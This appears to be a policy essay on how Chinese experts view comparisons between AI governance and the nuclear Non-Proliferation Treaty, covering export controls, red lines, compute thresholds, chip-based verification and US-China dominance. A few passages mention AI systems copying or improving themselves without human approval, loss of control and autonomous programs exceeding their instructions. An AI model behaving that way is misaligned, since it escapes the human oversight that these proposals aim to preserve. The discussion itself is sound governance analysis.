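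The articles describe a process in which forums build agreement, specialists turn it into standards and ethical rules, and development agencies help poorer countries apply them. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, provides ethical principles that 193 states have endorsed. The standards organizations ISO and IEC publish a management standard for AI that companies adopt voluntarily because it reassures customers and makes products easier to sell abroad. The UN's industrial development agency runs projects with companies such as Huawei.

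Most of the IAEA's work has a counterpart in this chain. The standards bodies write rules, as the agency does for nuclear safety, and the development agencies spread the technology, but none of them carries out anything like safeguards. Feng and Zhang acknowledge that international organizations lack enforcement powers and that rich countries hold most of the resources. A regime complex avoids ranking countries by law, but it would not stop a determined developer and may favour countries that can afford to send experts to every forum.

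Su and Jia's article shows that the argument is being made in China, but a single article cannot show how common it is. Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi studied Western opinion systematically, analysing 911 publications on AI that seven think tanks issued between January 2023 and April 2026. They found that national security and great-power competition had become central to the debate. A similar study of Chinese articles could show whether Su and Jia's reference to the NPT is an exception, but no one has yet done one.

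### What latecomers do

The Chinese articles discuss inequality in AI more than they discuss the NPT. Li Yan warns that gaps in computing power, data and influence over standards could produce "a new North-South problem", and calls for an end to "rule hegemony". These remarks are at most implied comparisons with the NPT, since Li's examples concern the economy and standard-setting, and a developing country could make the same complaint about trade or patents.

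Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang ask what countries can do in a "latecomer domain", their term for a field in which a country lags in technology and experience and has little say over the rules. Latecomer status varies by field, so a country with strong institutions may still be a latecomer in chips or AI models. China is a good example, since its AI models are much closer to the frontier than its chipmaking machines. The NPT, by contrast, uses a single cutoff date to determine which countries count as nuclear-weapon states.

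Cai and Guan's main examples of outside pressure are American export controls and the EU AI Act, which affects companies outside Europe. They also argue that powerful states sometimes break rules while claiming to uphold them, and that standards presented as "global best practices" can preserve colonial hierarchies. Chinese diplomats make similar points about nuclear double standards, but Cai and Guan base theirs on theories of how international norms spread.

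They expect latecomers to be selective. African governments, for instance, have welcomed the parts of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics that promise training and technology transfer, but have been cautious about clauses that might restrict data flows. Countries can also adapt foreign rules to local needs or write their own.

Su and Jia describe latecomers racing to avoid being shut out, while Cai and Guan describe them bargaining over which rules to accept. Both accounts may be right, but about different countries. A state with capable companies and large data centres can race. Most governments in Africa or Latin America have neither, and will get more from negotiating.

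Another article in the Fudan journal, however, gives China a reason to advance in AI before global rules are settled. Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng, of East China Normal University, argue that the EU has written strict AI rules without the industry to make others follow them. They cite Stanford University figures showing that American companies released about 73% of the leading large models in 2025 and Chinese companies 15%, with Europe far behind. In their view, rules spread only when a country also has the technology and the capacity to enforce them. A government that accepted this would have a motive to move quickly even if it had never thought about the NPT.

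## Chinese experts who borrow from nuclear control

While Su and Jia want people to stop thinking about AI in nuclear terms, other Chinese experts have proposed using individual tools from nuclear control for AI. Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, wants governments to share information about misuse. Researchers at Tsinghua University draw on export controls and each state's duty to police its own companies. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who has criticized the NPT's hierarchy, proposes a military hotline and red lines around nuclear command. Chinese scientists have also signed international statements in favour of registering powerful models and creating an international body.

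### Sharing information about misuse

Liao directs the academy's Institute of World Economics and Politics. On 9 September 2026 he published *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* ("Joining Hands to Advance Global AI Governance") in Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper aimed at intellectuals. He accuses a few developed countries of monopolising algorithms, advanced computing power and data. He also accuses unnamed countries of using AI to pursue technological hegemony with a "small yard, high fence", a phrase American officials used for strict controls on a few technologies. These passages contain at most an implied comparison with the NPT.

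In the same article, according to ChinaTechNews' English summary, *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), Liao suggests that governments explore cooperative mechanisms, inspired by nuclear non-proliferation regimes, for monitoring AI misuse and sharing information about it. He is concerned about terrorists and criminal gangs, who can use open models and commercial services to attack networks or make dangerous materials. He considers some developing countries a weak point because they lack the means to detect such misuse.

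Liao borrows little from nuclear control. As summarized, his proposal refers to non-proliferation regimes in general, without an explicit comparison to the NPT. Its closest nuclear counterpart is probably the IAEA's incident and trafficking database, through which more than 140 states voluntarily report lost, stolen or smuggled material, with nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states reporting on the same terms. ChinaTechNews headlined its summary with the words "Beijing Demands UN Controls", although the proposal was a scholar's suggestion and not a government demand.

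Liao attacks AI monopolies in the article but still finds something useful in nuclear non-proliferation, so a complaint about monopoly is poor evidence that a writer rejects the nuclear precedent.

### Terrorists, export controls and the NPT

The most detailed borrowing from nuclear control is in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Non-State Actors' Misuse of AI and Its Effects on International Security"), a collection of six essays on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published it in March 2026, a month after discussing the subject in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organization.

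Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS and one of the six authors, draws an explicit comparison with the NPT. Zheng calls the treaty the cornerstone of the non-proliferation system and says its core aims included keeping nuclear weapons from non-nuclear-weapon states and non-state actors. Zheng notes that the treaty mainly binds states, but that over time governments found an indirect way to restrain everyone else by controlling key materials, making each state responsible for its own companies, laboratories and citizens, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng does not complain about the status of non-nuclear-weapon states.

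Zheng thinks this experience would be hard to copy. AI is easy to obtain and mostly commercial, and models, computing power and data are spread across civilian life, so governments cannot prevent proliferation simply by limiting quantities or controlling materials. Zheng still uses the word "non-proliferation" for AI, but to mean a multilateral arrangement against the most dangerous uses, with less emphasis on controlling the technology itself.

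The main element that remains from the nuclear regime is each government's duty to police people on its own territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, states that duty more directly than the NPT does. It requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. An AI version would not need to divide states into two classes, as the NPT does. Hendrycks and colleagues also presented the NPT as a barrier against terrorists, but they used that reading to support strict licences for chips.

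Sun Chenghao, an associate research fellow at CISS, is more willing to control the technology. Sun wants governments to bring highly capable models and key equipment into multilateral export controls. Sun says the best-known existing controls mostly serve to win a technological competition, but thinks they also help to keep capable models from unidentified users. The example is the American diffusion rule, which China's commerce ministry had condemned fourteen months earlier. (Sun gives the rule's threshold for frontier models as 10^28 operations, a hundred times the real figure.)

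Sun also suggests adapting the US Commerce Department's validated end-user programme, which approves trusted foreign buyers in advance. Cloud companies would then have to check the background of anyone training a large model on rented machines. Sun points out that non-state actors could otherwise rent computing power in countries with loose rules.

These checks on cloud customers would probably catch few terrorists. A customer who can rent the tens of thousands of chips needed for the largest training runs is almost certainly a company or a government. A terrorist group is much more likely to adapt a downloaded open-weight model or misuse a commercial chatbot. The checks would therefore mostly affect ordinary developers, and possibly whole countries whose regulators other governments do not trust. Sun seems aware of this danger and warns against labelling countries of the Global South as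 unsafe.

Sun also wants the government to hold Chinese companies and institutes responsible for the open-weight models they release. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS and later one of Amodei's critics, proposes that developers decide what to release openly based on capability. She would allow open release of general reasoning and coding abilities but restrict models that have been shown to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a rule would strongly affect Chinese companies, because they publish many of the most capable open-weight models. Xiao therefore accepts a disadvantage to China, although she also warns that closed models could concentrate power in a few technology companies.

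Two of the essays use a model from outside nuclear control. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University suggests learning from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Lu wants a convention with minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models and for transparency about algorithms, backed by regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time and money to meet targets that eventually applied to everyone, whereas the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has no end date.

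Qi Haotian's theory of risk predicts cooperation where a danger is serious and easy to identify. Qi recommends learning from public health's early-warning networks, and wants the United States and China to begin with limited steps, such as safeguards that stop models from giving dangerous chemical or biological advice, and joint discussions of crisis scenarios. Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because such limits could hold back developing countries.

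### Red lines around nuclear command

Jiang's proposals on AI in war appeared in early September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, alongside those of Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Jiang wants explicit red lines that prevent AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems.

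Sisson proposes a similar limit on cyberattacks, under which only humans would have the authority to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it.

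Jiang adds that the two governments need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", or they could use the same words for very different practices. For example, one government might count an officer's approval of a list of targets in the morning as enough control, while the other might require an officer to approve each strike.

Jiang also proposes a hotline between the two armed forces for AI incidents. He has in mind a case where one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. The first government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, doubts that such a line would work in a crisis. She points out that Chinese officials refused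 American calls on the existing military line during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and that junior Chinese officers cannot act without approval from above, The Straits Times reports.

These proposals treat Washington and Beijing as equals, much as the Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow treated those two governments. They restrict certain uses of AI but not who may train a powerful model. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because an inspector cannot easily tell from outside whether a person or a program launched a cyberattack. Erica Lonergan similarly argues that the official US-China arrangements of September are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they lack enforcement and verification (Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

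Jiang supports red lines but does not want China to hold back generally. In an article with Ding Yi, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025) ("The Impact of AI in American Armaments on China-US Strategic Stability"), he argues that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. Ding and Jiang recommend that China greatly improve its own AI-enabled fighting capability while promoting a global framework for military AI. They favor cooperation despite their concern about American hegemony, but they expect China to negotiate from a stronger position.

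### Thresholds and an international body

In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, rejected a single fixed threshold in favour of levels of response that change with the risk, and asked American companies to disclose information first. Compute thresholds become less reliable over time because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same capability, and flexible levels would address this weakness. But someone must decide when the risk has changed, and governments that distrust each other may disagree about that more than about a number. The request for American disclosure reverses the order of the NPT, as Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators would.

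The boldest proposals signed by Chinese scientists come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, participants asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. In Beijing in March 2024, they asked each government to register models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds. Neither statement gives a figure, so the signatories did not have to agree on whether the compute threshold should be 10^24 or 10^26 operations.

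The Beijing statement begins by recalling that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. It then sets red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The signatories also wanted to prevent the most dangerous technologies from proliferating while giving everyone broad access to the benefits of AI. This resembles the NPT's exchange of restraint for peaceful technology, although the statement does not name the treaty and would apply its rules to every country.

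The Beijing signatories proposed an enforcement measure that would make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its rules. The closest parallel in the NPT is Article III.2, on nuclear exports, but it restricts what a country can buy, while the Beijing proposal would restrict what a country's AI companies can sell. The United States and China would lose the most from a bad audit because their companies have the most to sell.

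In Venice in September 2024, the scientists went further and called for an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures. These were registration, disclosure and "tripwires", warning signs that require a response once a model shows them. The body could later set standards for verifying that countries comply. It would have some of the IAEA's functions, but their statement does not specify who would have votes or vetoes. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for verifiable red lines and a coordinating body for safety authorities.

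### Which targets make borrowing easier

In these texts, Chinese experts seem most willing to borrow from nuclear control when the concern is terrorism, accidents or nuclear command systems, and more reluctant when a rule would determine which states may build advanced AI.

| Authors | What they borrow | Main danger | Who would face limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao | Monitoring and information-sharing | Criminals and terrorists | Nobody directly |
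| Zheng | State responsibility for private actors | Terrorists and hackers | People and companies in every country |
| Sun | Export controls and checks on buyers | Terrorists | Cloud customers, perhaps whole countries |
| Jiang | Red lines and a hotline | Accidents, attacks on nuclear command | The United States and China equally |
| Beijing and Venice signatories | Registration, audits and limits on proliferation | Loss of control and misuse | Advanced developers in every country |

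Zheng gives the clearest reason for this pattern. Misuse by non-state actors such as terrorists is a promising subject for the United States and China because they can limit the most dangerous uses without limiting their own ability to develop AI. A ceiling on training, by contrast, would require each country to give up something it wants. Misuse is also a fairly technical subject and less ideological than trade or military affairs.

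The scientists' statements complicate this explanation, since their Chinese signatories accepted thresholds and international audits for the most advanced models, including Chinese ones. The rules in these statements limit what anyone may build, without listing which countries may build it. Whether these experts accept a control may therefore depend on equal treatment rather than on the type of danger. If so, they might accept a rule on superintelligence that restrained every developer more easily than a modest chip rule with a list of trusted countries.

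Sun's proposal for multilateral export controls also tests this explanation, because governments would have to agree on a list of acceptable customers. If the list is based on how well each country regulates its cloud companies, it could come to resemble the tiers of the diffusion rule, even though its purpose is to stop terrorists. Experts who accept such controls may later have to decide whether they also accept ranking states.

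The choice of topics may also explain part of the pattern. CISS published its essays after a dialogue on non-state actors with two foreign partners, and Zheng's and Qi Haotian's essays first appeared on the Brookings website. Organizers of such dialogues tend to choose subjects on which both sides can say something constructive. The essays show that Chinese experts are willing to borrow from nuclear control to stop terrorists, but not how the same experts would respond to a proposal for licensed states.

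### Signatories and office-holders

The Chinese signatories of the scientists' statements include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. They are prominent but do not speak for the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Yao as China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and former chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, is now the founding chair of CISS, according to her biography in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. The most famous Western signatories, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, could not commit their governments either.

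Unlike these scientists, Chinese officials have not asked for registration above a compute threshold or an international audit of Chinese rules. Registration itself would not be new, since China already requires many public generative AI services to file with the internet regulator, though this requirement depends on a service's capacity to influence public opinion, not on how much computing its developer used. Allowing foreigners to audit the system would be a much larger step.

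The same experts represent China abroad with some official support. Yao, Fu and Xue belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. They think Beijing backs the association mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions, and they found few signs that the association would take on domestic tasks such as testing Chinese models. The government can therefore benefit from its experts' reputation without adopting their proposals.

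Expert dialogues between China and the United States have a similarly uncertain influence. CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds since October 2019, and each institution has published three reports on AI terminology, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Diplomats call such meetings "track 2" because the participants do not negotiate for their governments. CISS also does commissioned research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, so a proposal discussed at one of these meetings could plausibly reach officials. Discussing it may also help both sides find words they can use later.

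In November 2024, five years after the first round of the dialogue, the two presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, a subject close to Jiang's later red lines. Experts may have helped prepare the agreement, but the governments also had obvious reasons to avoid handing nuclear decisions to a machine. The Straits Times reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles both AI and nuclear non-proliferation, so the officials who read these proposals probably know the NPT well.

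Joint texts and parallel proposals show that an idea can be discussed. Tsinghua published Zheng's comparison with the NPT under its own name and in Chinese, and Guangming Daily printed Liao's article, so Chinese institutions evidently do not treat nuclear comparisons as forbidden. The texts cannot show that the government would accept inspections or the disadvantages of a limit. Editors sometimes distance their publications from the views they print. In a February 2026 interview, Zeng Yi discussed an open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) introduced the interview with a note that the views did not necessarily represent the newspaper's.

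Foreign advocates may overlook this distance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the agreement with two vetoes, collected statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Xi's words show that the concern has reached the top of the government, but they fall far short of the commitment MIRI's researchers want, which is to stop training above 10^24 operations.

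Xue, who signs the scientists' statements and also advises the government, described a more cautious plan in *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* ("Building Institutions for Global AI Governance"), published in Guangming Daily on 15 October 2026. He wants countries to recognize one another's safety tests, starting with a technical framework in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded in Shanghai in July. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical questions, while great powers or small groups of countries would discuss highly sensitive ones. Countries outside those talks might well see them as an exclusive club, even though Xue's plan offers them open-source models and help with building their own capabilities.

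## Which design features invite the comparison and which weaken it

Chinese authors usually object to particular features of international AI control, such as a small group writing the rules, and rarely to every kind of control. Some accept other features, such as registration of powerful models. Two texts link such features to the NPT by name. Su and Jia warn that AI controls modelled on nuclear ones would remind governments of the treaty's limits on latecomers. Zheng cites the treaty when arguing for a narrower kind of non-proliferation, aimed at terrorists and criminals.

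The evidence is weaker for most features. In the table below, "attested" means a Chinese text about AI links the feature to the NPT. "Implied" means Chinese authors object to the feature, or prefer its opposite, without naming the treaty. "Inferred" means only a comparison of the design with the treaty's text suggests the link.

| Feature | Invites the comparison | Weakens the comparison | Chinese evidence |
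|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged members | Early developers keep what others must give up | One rule for every member | Attested: Su and Jia |
| Ceiling or reporting duty | A ceiling that preserves the leaders' advantage | A duty to report, with no limit on training | Inferred |
| Chip denial | Nationality decides who may buy chips | Chips for anyone who follows the rules | Implied: commerce ministry |
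| Who drafts the rules | One or two governments, or their companies | Negotiations open to all from the start | Attested: Su and Jia |
| Target | States without advanced AI | Terrorists and criminals in any state | Attested: Zheng |
| Access to benefits | A general promise | Fixed amounts of computing power, access or money | Implied: Beijing signatories |
| Duties on the leaders | A promise to negotiate later | Disclosure and restraint first, with dates | Implied: Liu |
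| Inspection | Leaders choose what inspectors see | The same inspections for everyone | Inferred |
| Open-weight models | A general ban on release | Limits only on models with proven dangerous abilities | Implied: Xiao |
| Revising the threshold | A fixed date, or changes that leaders can veto | Regular review without vetoes | Inferred |

The three attested rows come from just two texts. Su and Jia also come close to attesting the row on chips, since they describe the American diffusion rule as traditional arms control, organized by rival camps to build a technological blockade, but they discuss it separately from the NPT. The treaty is less restrictive than the rule was. Under Article III.2, a non-nuclear-weapon state can buy reactors and fuel once inspectors can check the material, whereas China could not have left the rule's lowest tier by admitting inspectors.

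Export controls are tempting because few suppliers make the most advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn note in AI Frontiers that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, dominates production. A control regime built around chips therefore gives great influence to the governments that can pressure TSMC and its suppliers, whatever its treaty says about equality.

The target of a rule can also change while its method stays the same. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of American export controls, specialists first saw control of computing power as a way to prevent misuse of AI in general, but in 2021 and 2022 the focus moved to China. A licence system for chips could start as a measure against terrorists and end up limiting a rival, an outcome Zheng wants to avoid. To prevent this, negotiators would have to write the purpose into the rules and give refused buyers a way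 to appeal.

The wording of a duty on AI leaders could determine whether it covers China. Zeng Yi, who signed the scientists' statements, told People's Daily (2026) that the world needs an efficient international body able to carry out its decisions. He said developed countries with advanced technology have a greater duty to prevent the blind development of superintelligence. China has some of the most advanced AI but officially calls itself a developing country, so a duty on "developed countries" could exempt it. Applying the duty to any developer above a compute threshold would avoid this.

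Some complaints about concentrated power are about companies rather than states. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, an article for a Hong Kong-based website, Li (2026) worries about power in the hands of a few technology giants. A Zhejiang University report of April 2026 lists both a "rules gap" and the concentration of computing power. The two texts make at most an implied comparison with the NPT, and better antitrust law might address Li's concern as well as a treaty could.

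### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Like the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, controls a technology with civil uses, but it forbids every member to develop, make, stockpile or use the weapons. Members that had stockpiles had to destroy them by a deadline, with inspectors present, whereas the NPT's disarmament clause sets no deadline. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both of them years late.

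The convention also uses thresholds. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a former chemical weapon now used to make plastics. Inspectors may visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes. Neither threshold limits how much phosgene a plant may make for civil purposes, and both apply in every member state. Countries with large chemical industries, including China, therefore receive many of the inspections. Under the NPT, the heaviest inspections fall on states without nuclear weapons.

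Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of chemicals, and no country has a veto. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. A similar procedure would let an AI treaty update its compute threshold as the technology changes, without leaving the decision to the leading powers.

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before it took effect and has accepted hundreds of foreign inspections under rules that also bind the United States. The two countries are not on fully equal terms, because American law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

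Export controls caused resentment even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for all its members. The Australia Group, made up mostly of Western suppliers, works outside the convention to coordinate its members' controls on chemical exports. Iran, Cuba and other developing countries have objected that states which have renounced chemical weapons should not face extra restrictions. The equal ban removed the grievance about privileged members, but states still resented the limits on supply. The same would probably happen under an AI treaty that left chip controls in place.

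The convention is an easier case than AI in one respect. By the 1990s most armed forces saw little use for chemical weapons, so they lost little by giving them up. Few governments see advanced AI that way. Campaigners still find the model attractive. An article on Common Dreams urges India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa to propose a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and cites the chemical and landmine treaties as successes.

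### What the restrained would get in return

The NPT promises non-nuclear-weapon states access to peaceful technology but does not say how much. Researchers on AI have tried to be more specific. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) links sharing to restraint by proposing that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and stop countries outside the arrangement from undercutting the rules.

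O'Keefe's title refers to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, uses the same history to ask whether the Global South will own AI or rent it.

The strength of the comparison depends on which benefit a treaty shares. Access to a model over the internet is closer to renting, because the supplier can end it. *Algorithm divide*, published by the United Nations University, says that some providers already limit access for geopolitical reasons. Supplying chips is closer to giving ownership, but the recipient could use them to train a forbidden model. Nuclear suppliers faced this problem too when India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

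A treaty could offer poorer countries their own data centres on condition that inspectors can visit them, much as non-nuclear-weapon states own reactors and accept inspections. The offer would look unequal unless American and Chinese data centres were open to the same inspectors.

In the Tsinghua essays, Lu proposes a common pool of AI safety technology to which countries would voluntarily contribute non-sensitive tools. This would raise few security objections, but a government that wants computing power would hardly see it as compensation for giving up powerful models. In the same collection, Qi Haotian sets three conditions for cooperation between China and the United States. It must be compatible with development, focus on specific dangers, and proceed in small steps.

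### Checking compliance without exposing models

Inspection is more acceptable when it does not reveal a company's secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state under a surprise inspection cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, so inspectors learn little beyond what the treaty requires.

Shavit (2023) describes an equivalent for AI in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to account for those records, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run on computers that both sides trust. They could then report whether the run had broken the rules, without taking the model away. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could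 assemble a large number of unregistered chips.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and a developer secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If each of those chips keeps a record that reveals the run, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). A run of 10^24 FLOP on about 330 H100s, as calculated earlier, would require a sample of roughly 900 for the same chance. Sampling would not find unregistered chips.

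The scheme has a political weakness because much of the necessary software would run on American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. A government that suspects Nvidia's chips is unlikely to trust its monitoring software. Both sides would need to inspect the software and the computers that check the records, or verification would give one side a technical advantage.

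### Three designs compared

The table below uses the ten features to compare a tiered export regime like the diffusion rule, a worldwide requirement to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a ceiling led by the United States and China like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

| Feature | Tiered export regime | Universal reporting duty | US-China ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged members | The favoured tier | None | Two, each with a veto |
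| Limit | On chip purchases | None | On training runs |
| Chip denial | By country | Not needed | For states outside |
| Who drafts | The United States | Depends on the negotiations | The United States and China |
| Target | States | Large developers | Developers and states outside |
| Benefits | Chips for favoured states | None promised | Chips and continued use of current AI |
| Duties on the leaders | None for the country that sets the rules | Leaders report most | The same ceiling as everyone |
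| Inspection | Security checks on buyers | Possible but not required | For all members, under two governments |
| Open-weight models | Exempt in the 2025 rule | Lawful if reported | New ones only below the ceiling |
| Revision | By Washington | By agreement | Needs both governments |

The tiered export regime has most of the features that invite comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restricts some countries without giving them the treaty's right to peaceful technology.

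A universal reporting duty invites the comparison least because it leaves every country free to train AI models. The first developers to cross the reporting threshold must report first, and for now these would be companies in very few countries. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* counts only 32 countries with data centres specialized for AI, and puts Africa and Latin America's combined share of global AI computing capacity at about 3%.

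This duty would become more uneven over time. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 could be matched with about 4 x 10^24 in 2029. The original developer would have had to report its model, while its imitators would fall well below the threshold. American companies could complain that they alone carry the burden, and regulators would want to lower the threshold. The duty might then begin to apply to developing countries just as they catch up, which would recall the NPT's treatment of latecomers. Negotiators could reduce suspicion by agreeing on a formula for lowering the threshold before anyone knows whom it will affect.

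Rules based on compute thresholds also have practical limits. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) points out that they assume AI infrastructure stays civilian, identifiable and stable. But armed forces already use commercial cloud services, and capable models increasingly run on small devices outside large data centres. A government could refuse to report on a data centre because its military uses it.

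A reporting duty cannot stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Several features weaken the comparison by requiring less of states, and people who fear superintelligence will consider that unacceptable. A ceiling can also apply equally to all states, but someone must enforce it, and the draft by Scher and colleagues gives that role to Washington and Beijing.

### A privileged seat for China

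Under the draft, China would have the same ceiling as every other member, but its veto would give it far more power than most. Its privilege would be power over how the ceiling is governed, whereas the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states are exempt from the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons. The United States could still deny China chipmaking equipment, but both countries would have more power than the states without a seat.

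Some Chinese experts already describe China and the United States as having a special role. The introduction to CISS's June 2026 collection on AI in the two countries calls them "two AI powers" that should work together on AI's development and governance. Zheng writes that they have unique capabilities and responsibilities. Jiang describes the nuclear precedent less favorably, as one in which the United States and the Soviet Union made treaties that set rules for the whole world. China objected to that arrangement in 1968, and under the draft it would take the Soviet Union's place in a similar one.

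China's exclusion would then no longer be a reason to compare the regime with the NPT, but other states would have reasons of their own. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists eight states with nuclear weapons, weapons programmes or ambitions that at first stayed outside the NPT: China, France, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, defended its nuclear tests in an article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. An Indian critic of an AI treaty could draw the comparison from India's own history with the NPT.

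Indian commentators objected to the dialogue between Washington and Beijing within weeks of its start, even though it imposed no ceiling. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* says the two powers have "built a private room for themselves". Hindustan Times' *Why the Sino-USA AI dialogue should matter to India* expects a tiered digital order that disadvantages the Global South "excluding China". Kumar (2026), in *Ahimsa against extinction*, treats superintelligence and its concentration in two countries as separate dangers, and argues that the rest of the world cannot merely accept others' decisions.

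In *AI World Order Should Move Past US-China Binary*, an interview by Debroy (2026), Golok Kumar Simili, a former technology chief at India's foreign ministry, favors several connected systems of AI technology in which developing countries help to shape the rules. Outside India, Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Both are complaints about a duopoly, so they are at most implied comparisons with the treaty. India also hopes to become an AI power itself, which makes Simili's view weak evidence of what countries such as Chad or Bolivia want.

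The Tribune reports that in September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call for control of the most advanced models. The signatories included the leaders of Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but the United States and China did not sign. They want the UN to consider a body, modelled loosely on the IAEA, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold. Because these smaller states are asking for inspection, their objection to a US-China regime would be about who runs it.

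A permanent seat would be awkward for China. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan University call China a "natural member" of the Global South and say it should help countries such as Brazil and Indonesia develop AI under their own control by combining open-source models with local installation. They warn that a few countries could monopolize technical standards and rules, and China's partners could say the same of a council with two vetoes. But Beijing has lived with a similar tension for decades under the NPT, where it has nuclear weapons and defends the right of countries without them to use nuclear technology peacefully.

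Zheng suggests that the two governments agree on a list of red lines and then use the UN to extend it to others, since cooperation between the two is necessary but far from sufficient. A treaty could go further and end the two vetoes on a fixed date. The vetoes would have to end automatically, or members might extend the arrangement, as the NPT's members did in 1995.

### Would a better design end the comparison?

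One objection is that Chinese officials and writers use the comparison as a bargaining device and would keep using it however a proposal was designed. China's history with the NPT gives this some support. China denounced the treaty before joining it and now calls it a cornerstone, though the treaty still divides states into the same two classes. The experts who told Global Times that both a slowdown and the rejection of one were containment also fit this view.

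The same history can also support the opposite conclusion, because China's own place changed when it joined the treaty as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. If its complaints depend on who holds the privileges, then how privileges are distributed matters in any negotiation, even if the complaints are partly tactical.

Chinese experts are also selective about which controls they oppose, which is hard to explain if they only want leverage. The export controls that Sun accepts, the licence terms and release delays that Xiao suggests for dangerous models, and the audits in the Beijing statement would all restrain Chinese companies. People who wanted to block control would have little reason to support these measures, although the experts would not have to carry them out themselves.

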